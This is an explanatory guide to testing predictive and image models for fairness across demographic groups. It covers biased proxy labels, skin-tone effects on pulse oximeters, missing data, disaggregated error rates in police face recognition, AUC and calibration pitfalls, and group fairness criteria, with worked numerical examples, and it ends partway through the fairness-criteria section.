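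Including equal numbers of people from both groups removes this pull towards the majority, but it does not make the task equally hard for each group. The image dataset's creators found that three face verification models, which check whether two photos show the same person, were less accurate for people who use the pronouns she/her. They traced the gap to greater variation in hairstyles. A developer might therefore do better to make the model less sensitive to hair than to collect more photos of this group.

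### Labels

The label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. Developers often use a proxy label, a quantity that stands in for what they want to know, because it is already in the records. The evaluator has to check whether the proxy means the same thing in each group.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for programmes offering extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The researchers had access to the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the target it predicted. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

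The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. Obermeyer and colleagues compared its scores with the patients' health in that year. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

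However, the algorithm showed little disparity between the two groups when predicting cost. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. An auditor who checked only its cost predictions would have found little wrong with it.

Both results can be true because the hospital's Black patients generated an average of $1,801 a year less in costs than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes for the gap, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors.

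To estimate the effect on who got help, the researchers simulated an algorithm with no such gap in health. They replaced White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, and continued until the next pair was equally ill. The share of Black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase came from swapping patients, not from a new model, though it is sometimes described as the result of changing the label.

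Obermeyer and colleagues tested the label in a separate experiment. They trained three models in the same way, each with a different target, and examined the 3% of patients with the highest predicted risk:

| Target | Black patients in the highest-risk group | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
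| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, which was also sicker overall. The algorithm's manufacturer then repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Predicting a combination of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

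Doctors' judgement made much less difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores.

This kind of check needs a second measure of the outcome, which may also be flawed. A chronic condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, and the Black patients in the study had fewer outpatient visits, so the true gap in illness may have been larger than 4.8 to 3.8. Laboratory results depend less on a doctor's judgement, but they exist only if someone orders the test. Zhao and colleagues warn that labels from health records may be especially unreliable in low- and middle-income countries, where diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney disease often go undiagnosed.

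Testers can list everything that has to happen before a label appears in the data, and check whether each step is equally likely for every group. An arrest record, for example, requires both an offence and a police officer who notices it. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that models trained on recorded crime partly predict where the police look, and that models trained on supervisors' ratings may learn their prejudices.

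Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, use the health-cost case to argue more broadly that an audit may simply certify an unequal policy if it starts after an institution has chosen the objective. They want auditors to record who chose the objective, what alternatives the institution considered, which proxies it used and what would happen without the system.

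Checking the labels partly answers this objection because it would have shown that cost was a poor proxy for need. But an evaluator who makes that check is assuming that need was the right thing to predict. Comparing records cannot settle whether a benefits agency should use a model to choose whom to investigate for fraud. An evaluator who has no say in that decision can still report who made it and state that the audit did not test it.

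### Measurement

Even a sensible target can depend on an instrument that works better for some people than for others. Pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger and use light to estimate blood oxygen, tend to overestimate it in people with darker skin.

In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five types of pulse oximeter that England's National Health Service had supplied to covid patients at home. They compared 11,018 readings from 903 intensive care patients with blood samples taken at the same time. Depending on the type of oximeter, readings were on average 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with darker skin than for those with lighter skin.

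Those seemingly small differences matter because patients at home were supposed to seek medical help when their reading fell to 94% or below. When the true level was 92% or lower, the oximeters showed more than 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of measurements for darker skin, compared with 1.2% to 26.9% for lighter skin. False alarms became rarer as skin got darker, so an evaluator who looked only at false positive rates would have thought the devices worked better for patients with darker skin. The patients studied were all on ventilators, so the exact rates may differ for people at home.

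Instrument errors can also cause errors in a dataset's labels. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study by Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, that compared two ways to count interruptions in breathing during sleep. Scoring based on oxygen readings identified roughly 20% fewer of the interruptions defined by airflow in Black participants than in White participants. A model trained on the oxygen-based scores would probably learn to miss the same interruptions. If the test data used those scores too, the model's misses would count as correct answers.

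To find such errors, evaluators need a good measure of skin tone. Martin and colleagues criticise earlier studies for relying on race, ethnicity or visual scales such as the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six skin types. They used a handheld device that measures lightness (L\*) and yellowness (b\*), and calculated the individual typology angle:

angle = arctan((L\* − 50) / b\*)

With a lightness of 65 and a yellowness of 15, the angle is arctan(15 / 15) = 45°, which counts as light skin. With a lightness of 35 and the same yellowness, it is −45°, which counts as dark. The angle is continuous, so an evaluator can see how errors change with skin tone without dividing people into groups.

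In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, recommended using both this angle and the ten-shade Monk scale. The trade publication MedTech Dive reported that the FDA's draft recommendations included testing at least 150 participants in three skin-tone groups, with at least a quarter in each group. In its 2013 guidance, the FDA had asked for at least 10 people, including two with dark skin.

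Few manufacturers seem to have reported even that much. Sleep Review, a magazine for sleep clinicians, described a study of the summaries that the FDA publishes when it clears an oximeter for sale. Only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any of 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before the 2013 guidance. Some manufacturers may have run tests that the summaries leave out, but a hospital choosing a device would have no way of knowing.

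Hospitals can't easily fill the gap from their own records. According to *Smartphone tristimulus colorimetry for skin-tone analysis at common pulse oximetry anatomical sites* (2025), they do not routinely measure skin pigmentation or record it consistently.

Annotators need a similar check. For the image dataset described earlier, three companies labelled the same 70 images. Their agreement was above 90% on the outlines and positions of faces and bodies, but only 70% on attributes such as hair colour. An evaluator should calculate agreement separately for each group, because a lower figure suggests that the labels for that group are less reliable. Annotators can also agree on a wrong answer, so the evaluator should compare their labels with independent evidence where possible, such as a biopsy for a suspected tumour on a scan.

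### Selection and missing data

Some people are missing from the data altogether. Zhao and colleagues found that younger, urban and better-off people are generally more likely to adopt health apps and wearable devices and to keep using them. Older, rural and poorer people, who often have greater medical needs, are more likely to be missing. Alderman and colleagues give other examples, including datasets that draw only on large city hospitals, questionnaires offered in only some languages, and curators who delete the records of people who do not fit a binary gender category.

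An evaluator can look for these losses by counting each group at every stage of data collection. Suppose a developer wants to train a model on smartwatch data, and two groups each have 1,000 patients:

| Stage | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients the model should serve | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Own a smartwatch | 600 | 300 |
| Keep wearing it | 480 | 180 |
| Have complete records | 432 | 126 |

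Group B makes up half of the patients but only 23% of the final data, a ratio of 0.45. Lending people watches could address the largest loss, and handling incomplete records better could recover up to 54 people in Group B.

The 126 people who remain may also be unusual. If they are richer or healthier than the other 874, giving their records more weight will correct the group's share but will not add information about the people who are missing. This can also distort estimates of how well the model performs for the group.

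Gaps within a person's record need the same attention. A missing blood test may mean that a doctor saw no need for it, or that the patient could not get to the clinic. If developers fill the gap with an average value, a seriously ill patient may look healthy. A higher rate of missing values in one group is a warning sign, as is a large share of people whose group is "unknown" or "other".

The stage-by-stage count works only if the evaluator knows who was in the starting population. A hospital can count patients who missed appointments but has no record of people who never sought care. To estimate their number, the evaluator needs an outside source such as a census, a household survey or a disease registry, and these can miss some of the same people.

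### The STANDING Together recommendations

For health data, the most detailed guidance on these checks comes from STANDING Together, an international project whose recommendations Alderman and colleagues published in December 2024. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed, including patients, doctors, data scientists and regulators. Of the 29 recommendations, 18 tell the creators of datasets what to document and 11 are for people who use the data to build or test AI products. This table shows how some of them relate to the four checks:

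| Check | What creators should document | What users should report |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Which groups are present, and which are missing and why | Whether the data represents the intended patients, and where it falls short |
| Labels | Who chose the labels, how they produced them, and which are at high risk of bias, such as proxies | Any use of characteristics such as race, or of proxies for them, in the product |
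| Measurement | Differences between groups in how curators acquired the data or in how uncertain the measurements are | How these limitations could affect the product for each group |
| Selection and missingness | Whom the collection process may have excluded, and how much data is missing in each group | Differences between the dataset's purpose and the product's |

Under the recommendations, users should also name in advance the groups that may be at risk, then look for problems in other groups. The recommendations set no minimum ratio for representation, only that datasets should represent the intended patients "appropriately". Alderman and colleagues intended them to prompt investigation rather than serve as a checklist. They are voluntary unless a funder or regulator requires them.

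One recommendation is that creators publish only totals for each group if details such as religion or sexual orientation could expose people to danger. The trade-off is that an evaluator can calculate representation from totals, but needs individual records to calculate error rates.

### FHIBE: a dataset for testing fairness

In November 2025, researchers at Sony AI published the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), an image dataset described in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*. They compared it with 27 datasets that others had used to test image models for fairness. Most of the 27 consisted of images scraped from the internet or taken from other scraped datasets. The creators had withdrawn seven of the datasets, and they mentioned getting consent from the people in the images for only four.

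FHIBE has 10,318 images of 1,981 adults from 81 countries and territories. Participants signed consent forms that covered the use of their biometric data, and they can withdraw their images at any time and keep their payment. The median payment was 12 times the local minimum wage. Participants also reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry, so nobody had to guess these from a photo.

About 45% of the images come from Africa, 41% from Asia and Oceania, and 4% from Europe. These shares don't match the world's population, though they don't need to in a test set. But dividing the images by age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone produces 1,234 groups with a median of only nine images each. When the researchers looked for the best- and worst-served groups, they included only those with at least ten people.

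They tested existing models on eight tasks, such as detecting faces and estimating body poses. The models tended to do best for people aged 18 to 29, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry, and worst for people over 50, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry. One exception was the face detector MTCNN, which performed best for a group of people with African ancestry who use she/her pronouns, and worst for a group with European ancestry who use he/him.

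The choice of test data could reverse a result. Models that detect people in images were more accurate for darker skin on FHIBE but for lighter skin on FACET, another fairness dataset. The researchers found that accuracy depended partly on how much of the body was visible. When they limited their analysis of one model to images showing most of the body, they found no significant difference by skin tone. A real difference is harder to detect in a smaller set of images, but the result suggests that poses explain at least part of the conflict between the two datasets' results.

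FHIBE has selection problems of its own. Participants had to answer questions in English, and the researchers removed 3,848 images because they suspected the person submitting them was not the person pictured. The removed images were more likely to show older people and people with lighter skin. The researchers suspect that higher payments for groups that were hard to recruit attracted some of the fraud. They then checked a random sample of 400 of the remaining people and found photos of 14 of them online.

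Many of the models also did better on FHIBE than on scraped images, probably because FHIBE's subjects tend to be close to the camera and in the centre of the picture. A good score on FHIBE may therefore overstate how well a model will work on a busy street.

The researchers paid about $308,500 to collect 28,703 images and published just over a third of them. They spent about $450,000 more on quality checks, legal services and a data platform. Collection alone cost about $30 per published image. At that rate, a training set of ten million images would cost about $300 million, so this approach is much more realistic for test data than for training data.

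## Measuring accuracy group by group

Once an evaluator trusts the data, they run the model on test cases and measure its accuracy separately for each group, which researchers call disaggregated evaluation. The test cases come from people whose records were not used in training. The evaluator applies the threshold that the organisation will use and counts the true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives for each group. The error rates calculated from these counts describe the decisions people will get. AUC and calibration measure the quality of the scores behind those decisions, and either can reveal a problem that the error rates miss.

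### Error rates at the working threshold

Gender Shades, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, made group-by-group accuracy testing widely known. They tested three commercial programs that classified a person's gender from a photograph and were about 88% to 94% accurate overall. None of the programs misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but the worst misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

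Face recognition is a different task, in which the program works out whose face is in a picture. In 2019 NIST reported that most of the algorithms it had tested for this task also performed differently across demographic groups. Verihubs, an identity-verification vendor, cites an example from NIST's 2022 follow-up. At the same threshold, the false match rate was one in 25,000 comparisons among Polish men aged 35 to 50 and about one in 35 among Nigerian women aged 65 and over. A table in NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, last updated in March 2025, shows how the rates of false matches and missed matches vary by age, sex and race for each algorithm.

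The UK has published more detailed figures for a program its police use. Police run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, and the program, made by Cognitec, returns the most similar faces. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, searched for photos of 401 volunteers among about 180,000 images (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025).

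In this test, the true positive rate is the share of searches that return the right person when that person is in the database. The false positive rate is the share that return a match when the person searched for is not in it.

| | Threshold 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, Asian people | 97.9% | 99.2% | 99.4% | 100% |
| True positive rate, Black people | 86.9% | 96.8% | 99.2% | 99.8% |
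| True positive rate, White people | 91.3% | 96.9% | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| False positive rate, Asian people | 0% | 0.2% | 4.0% | 43.7% |
| False positive rate, Black people | 0% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 51.0% |
| False positive rate, White people | 0% | 0% | 0.04% | 11.6% |
| False positive rate, Black women | 0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| False positive rate, Black men | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |

The threshold determines whether an evaluator sees a gap in missed matches or in false matches. At 0.9, the program makes no false matches, but it misses 13% of Black people and only 2% of Asian people. At 0.8, it finds nearly everyone, but its false match rate differs between groups. The 5.5% rate for Black people is an average of 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men.

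The Home Office says that the program finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the setting police use, and that it is more likely to wrongly return people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". In the laboratory's results, the true positive rate reaches 99% only at thresholds of 0.8 or lower, where the gaps between groups in false matches are large. Police had earlier raised the threshold to reduce the bias. They reversed the change after the share of searches producing a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

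An evaluator also has to check whom the errors harm. A false match does little to the unknown person in the submitted picture, but it may make someone in the database a suspect. The National Physical Laboratory therefore looked at whose photos came back as the top result in searches that should have returned nobody. At a threshold of 0.7, with equal numbers of searches for each combination of sex and ethnicity, 37% of these results were Black women and 4% were White men. When the laboratory reweighted the searches to match the people police arrest, 9% were Black women and 29% were White men. The mix of people police search for can thus affect who is falsely matched more than the algorithm's bias does.

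The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia, and said in December 2025 that operational tests would begin early in 2026. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the new program made no mistakes for any group at thresholds between 3052 and 3981 on its own scale. Differences between groups reappeared outside that range. At a much stricter threshold, for example, the true positive rate was 97.4% for Asian people and 92.5% for Black people.

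A perfect score on this test is encouraging but does not rule out errors. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, and finding no false matches among 60 people is compatible with a true false-match rate of up to about 5%. The photos were also mostly sharp and well posed, while police often search with stills from security cameras. The laboratory notes that police may need to adjust the threshold for pictures of different quality.

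A threshold that works for one program may be wrong for another, since each has its own scale. Campaigners made this complaint about Essex Police, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The force had said a setting of 0.6 or above would produce equitable results, but that figure came from a test of a different company's software.

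### What AUC within groups can miss

Because error rates depend on the threshold, evaluators often report AUC as well. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, so 1.0 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance. Evaluators usually calculate it separately within each group.

This can go badly wrong. Suppose a model gives these scores, and each of the four cells contains the same number of people:

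| | Has the outcome | Does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Group B | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Within each group, everyone with the outcome scores higher than everyone without it, so both groups have an AUC of 1.0. But a threshold of 0.55 misses every positive in Group B and flags every negative in Group A. If the evaluator pools the groups, a quarter of all positive-negative pairs have a positive from Group B scoring below a negative from Group A, so the pooled AUC is 0.75.

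Statisticians call a measure collapsible if its pooled value is a weighted average of the group values. AUC is not collapsible, because it can be 1.0 in each of two groups but 0.75 when the groups are pooled.

| Measure | How much each group counts in the pooled figure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | By its share of all people |
| True positive rate | By its share of people who have the outcome |
| False positive rate | By its share of people who do not have it |
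| Positive predictive value | By its share of people the model flags |
| AUC | No weights work, because the pooled figure also includes pairs from different groups |
| Expected calibration error (explained below) | No weights work in general, because opposite errors in two groups can cancel out |

The pooled AUC also depends on the mix of groups. If Group A makes up a share q of the population and both groups have the same base rate, the pooled AUC in this example is 1 − q(1 − q). It rises from 0.75 to 0.91 when Group A grows from half of the population to 90%, even though the model scores everyone the same way as before.

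Which of two models scores higher could therefore depend on the hospital. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) proves that checking whether one model does at least as well as another for every possible population mix is coNP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it quickly in general as the number of groups grows. A buyer who knows the local mix can instead calculate each model's AUC for that mix.

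An evaluator can catch the failure in the example by comparing people across groups. The cross-group AUC uses positives from one group and negatives from another. It is 1.0 for A's positives and B's negatives, and 0 for B's positives and A's negatives, which shows that the model ranks Group B's positives too low. Five groups would produce 25 AUCs, including the five within-group ones.

*A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single figure for each group, a group-level AUC calculated from every pair in which at least one person belongs to the group. In the example it is 0.67 for both groups, because each group appears in three equally common kinds of pair and the model ranks two of the three correctly. The low figure reveals a problem, but it is the same for both groups, so an evaluator still needs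 the cross-group figures to see which group is disadvantaged.

Wang and colleagues tried the measure on PREVENT, an equation that estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Their test set had records from 166,088 US patients, 1.8% of whom developed disease of the arteries. They also calculated a concordance index, which measures how often, of two patients, the one who falls ill sooner has the higher predicted risk.

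| Patients | AUC within the group | Group-level AUC | Concordance within the group | Group-level concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.772 | 0.790 | 0.777 | 0.765 |
| White | 0.773 | 0.789 | 0.776 | 0.767 |
| Asian | 0.785 | 0.710 | 0.769 | 0.840 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.781 | 0.710 | 0.779 | 0.841 |
| Public insurance | 0.676 | 0.825 | 0.683 | 0.630 |

The within-group figures are almost the same for Black, White and Asian patients. At the group level, PREVENT ranks Asian patients less accurately than others by AUC but more accurately by concordance. The group-level results for Hispanic patients and for people with public insurance also conflict.

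So few patients fell ill that both measures mostly compare someone who became ill with someone who did not, so they would normally agree. Differences in follow-up time might explain some of the conflict, but Wang and colleagues do not resolve it. Their results are good evidence that within-group figures are incomplete, but only weakly indicate which patients PREVENT works poorly for.

A low cross-group figure is not always a fault. A heart-risk model should usually score a 75-year-old higher than a 35-year-old, even though some 75-year-olds will stay well and a few 35-year-olds will have a heart attack.

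### Calibration for each group

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a model halved every patient's predicted risk, its AUC would stay the same, but doctors who relied on the numbers would undertreat people. Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025) make this argument about skin cancer in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*. They tested the three best entries from a 2020 melanoma competition, including a winner with an AUC of 0.949, and found that the models often overestimated risk and were poorly calibrated on new data. The newer of their two datasets had too few patients with darker skin to test calibration for them.

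To draw a calibration curve, an evaluator sorts a group's members into bins by predicted risk and compares the average prediction in each bin with the share who had the outcome. On a plot of one against the other, a well-calibrated model follows the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the distances from it:

ECE = Σ (people in the bin / people in the group) × |observed rate − average prediction|

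Suppose a group has 800 people with a predicted risk of 10%, of whom 12% have the outcome, and 200 with a predicted risk of 40%, of whom 60% do. The ECE is only 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.6 percentage points, but the model is wrong by 20 points for the people at highest risk. Roy and colleagues therefore also report the largest error in any bin. They calculate ECE with bins of equal width and again with bins that hold equal numbers of people, because the choice of bins can change the result.

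Measuring a model's accuracy on everyone together can hide errors completely. If a model predicts a rate of 30% for two groups of the same size, and the true rates are 40% and 20%, the pooled error is zero even though the prediction is off by 10 percentage points for each group.

In small groups, chance alone produces a calibration error. If everyone in a bin has a true risk of 30%, a perfect model's prediction will differ from the observed rate by about 11 percentage points on average in a bin of ten people, and by about 1 point in a bin of 1,000. An evaluator who compares a small group's expected calibration error (ECE) with a large group's will often see a gap even when the model is equally well calibrated for both.

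A well-calibrated model may still be unable to tell high-risk people from low-risk people. If 5% of every group has a disease, a model that gives everyone a risk of 5% is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding whom to treat. Evaluators therefore need to measure both AUC and calibration.

### RISED: turning the figures into a verdict

*RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) combines the two checks in a test for models that are about to go into use. By default, the gap between the highest and lowest group AUC should be at most 0.05, and no group's ECE should exceed 10 points, but users can change these limits. For the AUC gap, a model passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval is below the limit and fails only if the whole interval is above it; otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

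Bellibatlu and colleagues trained models on one synthetic and six real datasets. Here are four of the results:

| Data and outcome | Overall AUC | AUC gap between groups (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hospitals, 1999–2008: readmission of diabetes patients | 0.636 | 0.262 (0.110 to 0.346) | Fail |
| US health survey, 2024: heart disease | 0.836 | 0.328 (0.248 to 0.718) | Fail |
| US health survey, 2023: diabetes | 0.839 | 0.183 (0.113 to 0.240) | Fail |
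| US survey with laboratory tests, 2021–2023: diabetes | 0.964 | 0.075 (0.037 to 0.141) | Inconclusive |

All of these models passed the calibration check, so an evaluator who looked only at calibration would have missed the large differences in ranking. Looking only at the AUC gap can likewise miss poor calibration. In the example with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, the AUC gap is zero, but the ECE is 35 points in both groups. RISED would flag that model only through its calibration check, because its AUC gap uses only comparisons within groups.

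Some of the failures may look worse than they are, because noisy results from small groups tend to widen the gap. The test set from the 2024 survey had two ethnic groups with about 14 and 26 people. At the survey's average rate, each would include only one or two people with heart disease. Under RISED's own rules, groups of fewer than 30 should not count. Without these two groups, the gap falls from 0.328 to 0.221, which is still a clear failure.

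In the synthetic data, the model had its lowest AUC, 0.923, for people aged 75 and over. Age was also the model's most important input, so comparing people only within that age group removes much of the information that made the ranking easy. The model could be as good as possible for this group and still have a lower AUC for it than for others.

### When the best possible model has a gap

Suppose half the people in Group A have a 10% risk of an outcome and half have a 90% risk. In Group B the risks are 40% and 60%. A model that knows everyone's exact risk, with a threshold of 50%, produces these results:

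| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 40% |
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |

The groups have the same base rate and the model is perfectly calibrated for both, yet every other measure is worse for Group B. No model with the same information could do better, because the outcomes in Group B are harder to predict. The developers might find new information that helps, such as another blood test. Otherwise they could close the gap only by making the model worse for Group A.

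*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) describes four basic ways in which groups can differ. In each, even the best possible model may perform unequally across groups. What the evaluator has to adjust for to account for the gap depends on how the groups differ. The medical examples here are illustrations.

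| Case | What differs between the groups | Example | What accounts for the best model's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs, but not how they lead to the outcome | One group has more smokers | The mix of inputs |
| Outcome shift | How the same inputs lead to the outcome | One group has an unrecorded exposure to pollution | The mix of risk scores, if the model uses group membership |
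| Label shift | How common the outcome is, but not its signs | An infection is more common in one group but causes the same symptoms | The mix of outcomes, if the model does not use group membership |
| Presentation shift | The signs of the outcome, but not how common it is | A disease causes different symptoms in women and men | The mix of risk scores, if the model uses group membership |

Real populations may combine several of these. Telling the model which group a person belongs to should improve its predictions in every case except covariate shift, though it makes little difference when the other inputs already reveal the group.

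To test an explanation, Pfohl and colleagues reweight the whole population to resemble one group and compare the model's performance on the two. Suppose a model is 90% accurate for patients with one illness and 60% accurate for patients with several, whichever group they are in. Groups A and B have 1,000 patients each. In Group A, 80% of patients have one illness, compared with 20% in Group B, so the model's accuracy is 84% for A and 66% for B. The evaluator then:

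1. Finds that half of all 2,000 patients have one illness.
2. Gives each of them a weight of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, and each patient with several illnesses a weight of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, so that the whole population has Group B's mix.
3. Calculates the weighted accuracy, which is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%.
4. Subtracts it from Group B's actual accuracy.

The result is zero, so the mix of patients accounts for the gap. If Group B's accuracy were clearly lower than the weighted figure, the evaluator would have to look for another cause, such as bad labels or too little training data.

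In simulations of each case, the results generally matched the theory. Pfohl and colleagues then used US census data to predict whether people earned over $50,000 and whether they had public health insurance, and broke the results down by race and ethnicity. For insurance, knowing a person's group improved predictions for nearly every group, and the mix of inputs generally did not explain the gaps between groups. For income, knowing the group helped less and the mix of inputs explained more of the gaps.

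An explained gap can still be a problem. If the model makes equally poor predictions for everyone with several illnesses, the weighted comparison shows a gap of zero, even though better data might have improved those predictions. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a badly fitted model from a hard task. Whatever the cause, Group B's patients get more wrong answers, so a hospital might reasonably decide not to use the model for them. The analysis is most useful for choosing a remedy, since collecting more records from Group B will not help much if the model already predicts as well as its inputs allow.

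Accuracy measurements for each group are reliable only if the test data represents the people the model will serve. Suppose the true risk of a disease is 20% in two groups, but half of the ill people in Group B never see a doctor and are missing from the records. Of every 100 people in Group B, the data contains 10 who are ill and 80 who are healthy, a rate of 11%. A model that uses group membership will learn to predict 11% for Group B. It will look calibrated on test data with the same people missing, but it will underestimate the true risk by 9 percentage points.

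Whether a model remains correct for the full population depends on what causes this kind of selection. If only the inputs or the group affect who enters the data, the best model that uses both remains correct. If the outcome also affects who enters, as it does here, the model can become miscalibrated. Pfohl and colleagues show that neither a standard breakdown by group nor a weighted one is then reliable without assumptions about how people came to be missing from the data.

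### Finding groups that nobody named

A breakdown by group can reveal only failures in groups that somebody recorded. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tested software that looks for the others. They used 223,228 chest X-rays and a model that detects an enlarged heart. The method works as follows:

1. A separate, general-purpose image model turns each X-ray into a list of numbers that describe its appearance.
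2. A clustering algorithm groups X-rays that look alike and receive similar predictions from the heart model.
3. The evaluators assign new X-rays to these clusters and measure the heart model's accuracy in each.
4. They compare each cluster with the available records, such as age, sex, other illnesses and the angle of the X-ray, to find out what its members share.

Bissoto and colleagues found the clusters in one set of about 22,000 images and measured accuracy in another, which guards against mistaking random patterns for real groups. They compared the 15 clusters with 17 groups based on recorded information:

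| | Recorded groups | Discovered clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% to 94% | 61% to 92% |
| True positive rate | 39% to 60% | 10% to 98% |
| AUC | 0.82 to 0.88 | 0.67 to 0.89 |
| Groups whose accuracy differed significantly from everyone else's | 8 of 17 | 11 of 15 |

One cluster, associated with men with a high body mass index, had a true positive rate of only 10%. A hospital could send such patients' X-rays to a radiologist instead of relying on the model.

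The wider ranges probably exaggerate clustering's advantage over recorded groups, because the clustering uses the heart model's predictions. A cluster of images that the model classifies as positive will, almost by definition, have high true positive and false positive rates. Both rates are 98% in the cluster with the lowest accuracy, and Bissoto and colleagues could not identify anything else its members had in common. A comparison with clusters based on the predictions alone would show how much the images' appearance adds.

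Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the right answer was known. Bissoto and colleagues added two artificial marks to X-rays, a bright vertical line and a hospital tag, and made both more common in images of enlarged hearts, so that the model learned to rely on them. Without any information about the marks, the clustering separated images with neither mark, only the line, only the tag, and both. It also revealed gaps in accuracy that an evaluator who knew about only one mark would have missed. The marks were deliberately conspicuous, and subtler ones might be harder to find.

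In the real images, one of the worst clusters contained many patients with pacemakers, which suggested that the model was using the device as a sign of heart disease. Retraining with extra emphasis on that cluster raised accuracy for pacemaker patients, averaged over those with and without an enlarged heart, from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had labels for pacemakers, so chance could explain the improvement.

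The groups the software finds depend on how it describes the images. When Bissoto and colleagues switched to an image model trained on biomedical data, the gaps stayed about the same size, but 4 of the 15 clusters were now associated with lung diseases, compared with none before. Several clusters in both versions had no clear explanation, and a doctor would have to look through the images to find one.

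Other methods search for groups with poor calibration. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) does this for clinical risk models, and Dominique and colleagues do it for skin cancer. In the skin cancer study, the evaluators use half of the test data to train new models that predict where the original overestimates or underestimates risk, then check those predictions on the other half. If the errors occur where predicted, at least one group is miscalibrated, and the inputs that contribute most to the result suggest which group it is.

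## Choosing and computing group fairness metrics

Measuring a model group by group produces many figures, some of which nearly always differ between groups. A group fairness criterion specifies which figure should be the same for every group, and the matching metric measures how far the model is from meeting it, usually as a difference or ratio.

### Five criteria, one model

Group A in the running example has 1,000 people, half of whom have the outcome. Group B also has 1,000 people, but its base rate is only 20%:

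| Group B | Has the outcome | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output is yes | 160 true positives | 160 false positives | 320 |
| Model's output is no | 40 false negatives | 640 true negatives | 680 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The model is 80% accurate for both groups. Whether it counts as fair depends on the criterion:

| Criterion | What must be equal | Formula | Group A | Group B | Met? |
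|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | 50% | 32% | No |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| Equalized odds | True positive rate and false positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) and FP / (FP + TN) | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% | Yes |
| Predictive parity | Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | 80% | 50% | No |
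| Calibration within groups | Agreement between scores and outcomes | See below | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Calibration concerns the scores behind the decisions, so an evaluator can't check it from these counts. It requires that, for every score s and every group:

P(outcome | score = s, group) = s

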